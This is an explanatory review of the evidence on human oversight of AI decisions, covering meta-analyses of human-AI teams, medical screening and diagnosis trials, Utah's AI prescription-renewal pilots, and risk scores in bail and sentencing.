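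When an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together typically do better than the person but worse than the AI. In-Mind bases this partly on Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025), who examine why people often perform worse than a highly reliable system that supports them, and what might help. In-Mind lists examples from baggage screening, face matching and sports betting, and expects the gap between the pair and the AI alone to grow as AI improves. It applies the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means making something worse by trying to improve it, to human review, and suggests why reviewers do it. The person who is legally and ethically responsible for a decision wants to contribute something, and approving everything feels wrong even when it would give the best results. People also underestimate how accurate AI systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and give more credit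 to advice from humans.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people reject correct AI advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, but they kept their first answer 80% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong.

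Those figures imply that people caught roughly half of the AI's errors and spoiled roughly a fifth of its correct answers, a ratio of about 2.5. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, that ratio had to exceed 3.3 for people to improve on its accuracy. They were quite good at resisting bad advice, but good advice was so much more common that they added more errors by rejecting it than they corrected. This is an average, and in some of the ten datasets people with AI advice did better than the AI alone.

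### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in performance as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

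The two comparisons suit different decisions. If a hospital will keep its radiologists regardless and is deciding whether to buy them an AI tool, it should use the comparison with humans alone, which favours buying. If it already has a good tool and wants to know whether a radiologist makes the results more accurate, it should use the comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. This second comparison is a little harsh, because the better one is chosen after the results are known, and a hospital may not know in advance which it will be.

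Human-AI combinations outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected more than 60% of the AI's errors. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. People must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

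Institutions usually adopt an AI because it seems to do a task better than their staff, but those are the tasks on which a human reviewer is most likely to make its decisions less accurate.

The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI, but results for generative AI so far show the same pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

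AI agents did the searching, reading and coding for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as a sanity check, so some of the numbers may be wrong. They included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those now available. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern despite having almost no studies in common.

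Both also found that results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages predict little about a particular hospital or court. Many participants were students or online workers with no real patient or defendant depending on them. In the 2026 data, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the averages may not hold for trained professionals.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

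Some professionals have done much better than those averages suggest. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest scores, screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been receiving wrong values for some inputs, often zeros, and that some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low, an error no researcher could ethically have introduced as an experiment.

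De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have recognised many dangerous cases despite reassuring scores. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest.

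The screeners found it harder to spot scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they treated these scores much like correct ones. They investigated 66% of the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake.

The screeners had information that the faulty score lacked. They had heard the call, and they could see the correct history in the county's records even when the tool had received a zero. They had learned to assess families before the tool existed, so they knew what to look for in the raw data. They also had the authority to disagree with the tool, although they sometimes had to ask a supervisor. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* gives these advantages as a likely explanation, but a study of past decisions can't show which mattered most. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites supporting research which found that whether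 people can verify a claim themselves predicts how they rely on an AI better than whether the claim comes with an explanation.

The case is less encouraging than it first appears. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the one the model should have produced, whether or not it was wrong about the child. A screener with the right data on another screen is well placed to notice this kind of error. If the tool had calculated the score correctly but still misjudged a family, the same records might have misled the screener too. The figures also do not fit neatly into the formula, because the score covers only some of what a screener has to consider, so declining to investigate a correctly scored call is not necessarily a mistake. The county's newer staff may also do worse, since they have never worked without the tool.

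A radiologist is in a similar position to the screeners because she can look at the scan itself. An underwriter with an applicant's bank statements may be too. A judge who knows little beyond what went into the risk score has much less information to help her catch an error.

### Changing the order of review

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by requiring them to answer before they see the AI's answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Others help people judge how reliable the AI is, through explanations (discussed below) or a statement of its confidence. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to performance in the 2024 meta-analysis. Making people socially accountable may work better, as De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research in which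 it reduced automation bias.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer should be less likely to anchor on it, but they may anchor on their own answer instead. In Berger's data, the people who resisted switching had typically committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they then gave up a wrong answer only a third of the time.

Berger and colleagues therefore propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen no recommendation or explanation from the AI breaks the tie, so the first person doesn't have to choose between her own answer and the AI's. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

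When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The arrangement improves accuracy because the second person overturns far fewer of the AI's correct answers. But it also catches fewer of the AI's errors, so it may not suit anyone who wants a reviewer mainly to protect against them.

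The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that person must be competent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time, and the method did worse than three versions of AI advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues obtained all these results by recombining decisions that people had already made alone, so the results do not show how doctors or judges would behave if they worked this way every day.

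### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A reviewer could also check fewer cases. In-Mind describes systems that decide alone when their confidence is high and pass a case to a person when it is low, or when that person is known to be good at such cases. The formula shows why this might help. Suppose the haemorrhage tool has high confidence in 800 of 1,000 scans and gets about 776 of them right. It has low confidence in the other 200 and gets about 124 right, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct results lowered accuracy to 89.5% when she checked every scan. If she checks only the 200 low-confidence scans, she corrects about 30 errors and introduces about 6, which raises accuracy to 92.4% with a fifth as many scans to review.

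She does better because errors are common among the uncertain scans. There are fewer than two correct results for every wrong one, so her ratio of 8 is more than high enough for her overrides to help. Among the confident scans there are 32 correct results for every wrong one, so her overrides do more harm than good.

The example assumes that the tool's confidence is a useful guide to its errors and, optimistically, that she is as good at difficult scans as at easy ones. There is little evidence from people at work. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a method for dividing medical diagnoses between full automation and human effort that was more accurate than either alone. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to humans and AI in advance, which is different from dividing up the cases, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to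 chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where humans and AI divided the work, but they warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

Even if routing works, nobody reviews the tool's most confident mistakes before they reach the patient. The example has 24 such mistakes, and only systemic oversight could reveal whether they mainly affect one group of patients. The hospital would also no longer have a human in the loop for four out of five scans, and it would have to tell this to patients who took comfort from the radiologist's presence.

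## Doctors reviewing AI: what the trials show

Breast screening in Sweden provides the best evidence so far that doctors and AI can share work well. In standard double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, and software called Transpara was used to select those that needed a second. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists also had the software's help while they read.

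The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or double reading and excluded 19 from the analysis (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports the results of the trial's three published analyses.

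| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) than screening without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, they recalled only slightly more women for tests with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

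Finding more cancers does not prove that screening improved, because single readers might still have missed dangerous ones. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial showed, as intended, that AI support was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. It did not show that AI support was better, because the results were consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

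Some of the publicity went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, which could easily be due to chance. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Sánchez treats that comparison as descriptive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers found at screening were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

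The main limitation of MASAI for judging human oversight is that it had no group in which the software decided alone. The trial shows that one or two radiologists with AI did at least as well as two without it, but not how much the radiologists added. A retrospective comparison of software versions gives some idea. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. The rest, about one in eight, would have been read by only one radiologist. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%. A hospital that installs the newer version therefore changes how many radiologists read some cancers, so its arrangement is not quite the one the trial tested.

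In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading. It saves less work than MASAI's, but the AI can't influence the radiologists' first impressions.

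### When the AI is wrong

MASAI tested an entire screening arrangement, in which the software made mistakes at its usual rate. To find out how doctors respond to particular mistakes, researchers have to plant them. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

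Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column applies the earlier formula to these figures, with suggestions that were right in 70% of cases.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
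| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The middle column shows the catch rate. Inexperienced radiologists corrected a fifth of the AI's wrong suggestions but also changed a fifth of its right ones to wrong answers, so they overrode the AI no more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Only the very experienced group did better than the AI alone, by just over one percentage point.

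These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. The AI was fake, it was wrong far more often than products on the market, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists had also just seen it get ten cases in a row right. But radiologists in a clinic build confidence in much the same way, over thousands of cases, and the AI's errors there are rarer and easier to forget.

Experience also protected doctors looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which wrongly marked harmless vessel variations on some of them. Inexperienced readers considered 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers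 and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the ranking by experience agrees with that of Dratsch and colleagues.

An AI can also mislead doctors when it fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is a concern for arrangements like MASAI's, where only one radiologist reads the examinations that the software rates as less risky. If the same thing happened in that Swedish trial, the software's benefits elsewhere must have made up for it, since interval cancers did not increase noticeably.

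Radiologists also read mammograms differently in a study than they do at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than a normal screening list. AI support reduced their sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut the average time for a double reading from 21 seconds to 13. Even without AI, they caught many more of the cancers, and raised many more false alarms, than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. People who expect to find cancer look harder for it, so small reader studies are better evidence of how a mistake happens than of how often it would happen in a clinic.

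In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that doctors need to be as cautious with a second doctor's opinion as with the software's.

### Why good advice may not help

Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so the history included information the AI didn't have.

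Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each answer with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those five. They measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating patients who have a condition from those who don't. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists tested. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgment would have scored 0.88, so working together could have improved on the AI alone.

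When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates closer to them, and the average gap between the two shrank by 18%. But the radiologists were no more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the expert standard by 4%.

AI predictions had no effect on average because the gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions that a condition was very unlikely helped radiologists, while uncertain predictions did harm. Radiologists who were unsure did better with AI predictions, but those who had been confident that a condition was absent did worse.

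Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from her own reading.

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that he doesn't. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI added to her own. The radiologists in the experiment instead gave the AI less weight than their own reading (*b* < *d*), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

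The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half of all patients with a similar history have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 70% because of a faint shadow. The AI also gives 70%. If its prediction is based on separate evidence, she should now be about 84% sure. If it is based on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 70%. Counting the shadow twice can push her estimate past the right answer and make her decisions worse than if she had never seen the prediction. Underweighting the AI would not do this, because her estimate would still move in the right direction, but not far enough.

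Most cases should therefore go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This changes the earlier idea of sending people only the uncertain cases, because a radiologist may read those cases better without seeing the AI's estimate. Better training might change the conclusion, since Agarwal and colleagues calculate that assisted reading would suit many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. However, their participants had already read about the AI's performance, worked through 50 examples and passed a comprehension test, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

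The experiment used past cases and an older academic algorithm, and its main results concern only two broad groups of chest conditions. Still, those results need to be reconciled with MASAI's. One difference is that MASAI's software allocated the work as well as advising on it. Another is that it marked images to show doctors where to look, while the experiment's algorithm gave them only a probability, with nothing to inspect. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when doctors can easily check its output, although nobody has tested this directly.

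Colonoscopy fits that explanation. During the examination, software marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the doctor can check them straight away. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Much of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial followed patients long enough to show whether fewer of them got cancer.

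### Doctors with language models

A language model's diagnosis is much harder to check than a mark on a scan, because checking it takes nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

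Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not investigate why physicians with access to it gained so little. They may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

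The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. With a stronger model, as with the more accurate haemorrhage tool, doctors have to be more selective in their overrides to do any good. The model also had an advantage in scoring 92%, because the cases were written summaries. Somebody had already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which facts to include. In a consultation, a doctor can catch a mistake by noticing a fact that the model was never given.

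Another randomised trial tested how accurately physicians reason when the model is wrong. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI, worked on six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. For half of them, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions.

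The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But it does show that a hospital cannot treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that a reviewer will catch the model's errors.

### What happens to skill

Doctors who oversee AI for years may also get worse at the task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. Because some procedures still took place without AI, they could compare unassisted performance in the three months before its introduction with the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced.

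They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

This was an observational study that did not assign patients or periods at random. The patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the centres may have changed something else then. Doctors might also have used AI on the patients they were most worried about, leaving easier cases for unassisted procedures. Even if AI caused the fall, three months of data cannot show whether it lasts. The endoscopists may have lost skill, or merely become less attentive when the usual marks did not appear. Sánchez, who searched for and selected studies alone, found no other direct evidence of such a loss in medicine.

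Patients could still benefit from AI despite a decline like this, because a clinic that always used the software might find more adenomas than before. In the two colonoscopy trials, AI raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points, more than the fall in Poland, though the patients and hospitals differed.

But it would make the doctor a weaker overseer. She can only correct the software when she sees something it missed, and that takes the same skill as finding an adenoma unaided. As that skill fades, she catches fewer of the software's misses, yet the clinic's overall results may stay good as long as the software works well. She would also disagree with the software less often, which managers could mistake for a sign that it had improved. The problem would become obvious only when the software failed or handled a new kind of patient badly. By then, she might have few colleagues left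 who had learned to work without it.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals record how often doctors override AI and regularly test how well they work without it. Testing would take time away from patients, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents harm. But a hospital that doesn't test its reviewers cannot tell whether they could still do the job without AI.

### Failures that no single doctor could see

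Even skilled doctors may not notice that a system performs badly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors could ignore the alerts, and presumably many did. But each doctor saw one patient at a time, and when the model missed a case, there was no alert for the doctor to review.

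The flaw can also lie in what the developers chose to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 people to examine an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

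Both examples are failures of systemic oversight, which becomes the main protection once a hospital removes the doctor.

### Systems that act without a clinician

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness, is the best-established case. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system gave results without a specialist checking them. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting targets the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand.

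This system relies on testing before use, a narrow task and a limited set of results instead of a person reviewing each case. False alarms are easier to correct than missed cases. If 100 of 1,000 people screened have the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and raise about 84 false alarms. An eye specialist who examines the people with positive results can correct the false alarms, but the 13 people missed receive a negative result and may hear nothing more until their next screening.

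Utah has gone further by letting AI take part in treatment. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity, name the drug and answer questions about side effects and changes in their health, and the AI decides whether a renewal looks safe. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The law would not ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that the state will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

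Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals removes the doctor in stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Other accounts differ. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* says the first 250 decisions in each drug category need approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

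Other safeguards are meant to take over as the physicians withdraw:

- The AI passes cases to a physician when it is unsure or information is missing.
- Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a physician, according to Healthesystems.
- Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state.
- It must send the state monthly figures on renewals, refusals and how often physicians agreed, and report any harm it learns of.
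- Patients keep their legal remedies, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

The last three come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

So far the pilot has mainly tested an AI consultation that a physician approves afterwards. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, who thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of those referrals.

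This means about 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would have held back about 65 of them, and both physicians would have held back about 22. If nobody checked beforehand, all 720 would go to the pharmacy.

The 97% figure is generous, because a second physician could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but apparently nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, a physician reading its summary might well agree with its decision. The state has started an independent review. One of Doctronic's founders has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, which would reduce needless referrals but might also approve some requests that a physician should see.

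After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

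The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the pilot stopped. In an April letter, it complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates between the AI and a physician don't measure this risk, because a renewal can be safe enough to approve even when a proper appointment would have led to a better drug. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. It later set up a working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list.

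Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (October 2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal. The results therefore describe a system with a human in the loop and provide little evidence of how it would perform without one.

Utah is nevertheless extending the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, for prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy and acne. The acne app, from Nolla Health, can prescribe eight creams and gels to patients who have never had them. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then checks at least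 10% once a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The app writes each prescription under a clinician's name.

Monthly spot checks can reveal a pattern of errors, but they protect few individual patients. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 10 of them are unsuitable, and a physician checks 100 at random. On average, she would see one of the 10, and she would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Any she did find might be weeks old. For acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, that delay may be acceptable. For some of the drugs on Doctronic's list, such as those for high blood pressure or depression, a month could be far too long.

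## Judges and police using AI: what happens to their decisions

Courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), supporters hoped the scores would make these decisions more consistent and reserve jail for the most dangerous defendants. In the research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges evidently do not just copy the scores, but it is much harder to find out whether they depart from them in the right cases.

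### How a criminal record becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that works in two stages. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The first stage uses an arrested person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag people with an elevated risk of violent crime. It does not use race or gender. The second stage, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with state law, local policy and the county's resources to recommend conditions of release.

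The recommendation therefore contains a policy choice as well as a forecast. Two counties could give the same defendant identical scores but make different recommendations, because one tolerates more missed hearings. Somebody set that tolerance long before the defendant's hearing, and a judge who reads "cash bail" on the printout may not know who set it or why.

In Dane County, a court commissioner holds the first hearing and chooses between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which he must pay before he can leave jail. At one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The court thought it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. Using a score as a tie-breaker seems sensible if the score is good, but a poor score would be no better than a coin toss and would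 still make the decision look better supported.

### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a sentencing judge could use a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer kept its method secret. Eric Loomis argued that the secrecy prevented him from challenging the tool's scientific validity, and that it was wrong to take his gender into account. The court ruled against him, although neither he nor the sentencing judge knew how the tool had calculated his score.

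The court reasoned that Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the score, and that the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the score. It also ruled that judges may not rely on a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. Any report to a judge that contains a score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court was also concerned about how the tool's risk factors correlate with race and about Wisconsin's failure to test it on the state's own population. Abrahamson added in a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge who considers a score must record a meaningful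 process of reasoning.

Critics of the decision doubt that warnings and discretion protect defendants much. A judge who reads that a score may be biased does not learn how large the bias is or whether it affects the defendant before her. She can ignore the score, discount it by an arbitrary amount, or use it as before, but none of these helps her recognise a wrong score.

A judge's freedom to disagree with a risk score is also limited, because she cannot see which facts raised it. Loomis could have corrected a wrong date in his record, but he could not have argued that the formula gave the date too much weight. The ban on letting a score determine the sentence is hard to enforce, because a judge can honestly list other reasons for a sentence even if she would have chosen a shorter one without seeing the score.

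Changing when a judge sees the AI's score might help more. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which volunteers judged guilt from testimony, with AI support that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong, they were more accurate if they gave their own judgment before seeing it. Seeing correct advice first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second, larger one. A court could copy this by withholding the score until the judge has recorded a provisional decision. However, the volunteers were not judges, and a judge who has already recorded a decision may be reluctant to change it.

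### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested its score, the PSA, in a randomised trial, which courts rarely do. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the score in a random half of first hearings, and nobody saw it in the other half. Griffin and colleagues followed the cases for two years.

The commissioners did respond to the tool. The table shows their decisions for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

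| Decision | PSA available | PSA not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on what happened next. People faced new criminal charges or arrests in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. There were no statistically significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

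Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimate that about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, even a perfect score and a perfect reviewer could have prevented very little crime, though they could still have spared people unnecessary bail.

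According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to begin printing the assessment in January 2020 for eligible defendants in custody. The final summary of these results appeared four years later.

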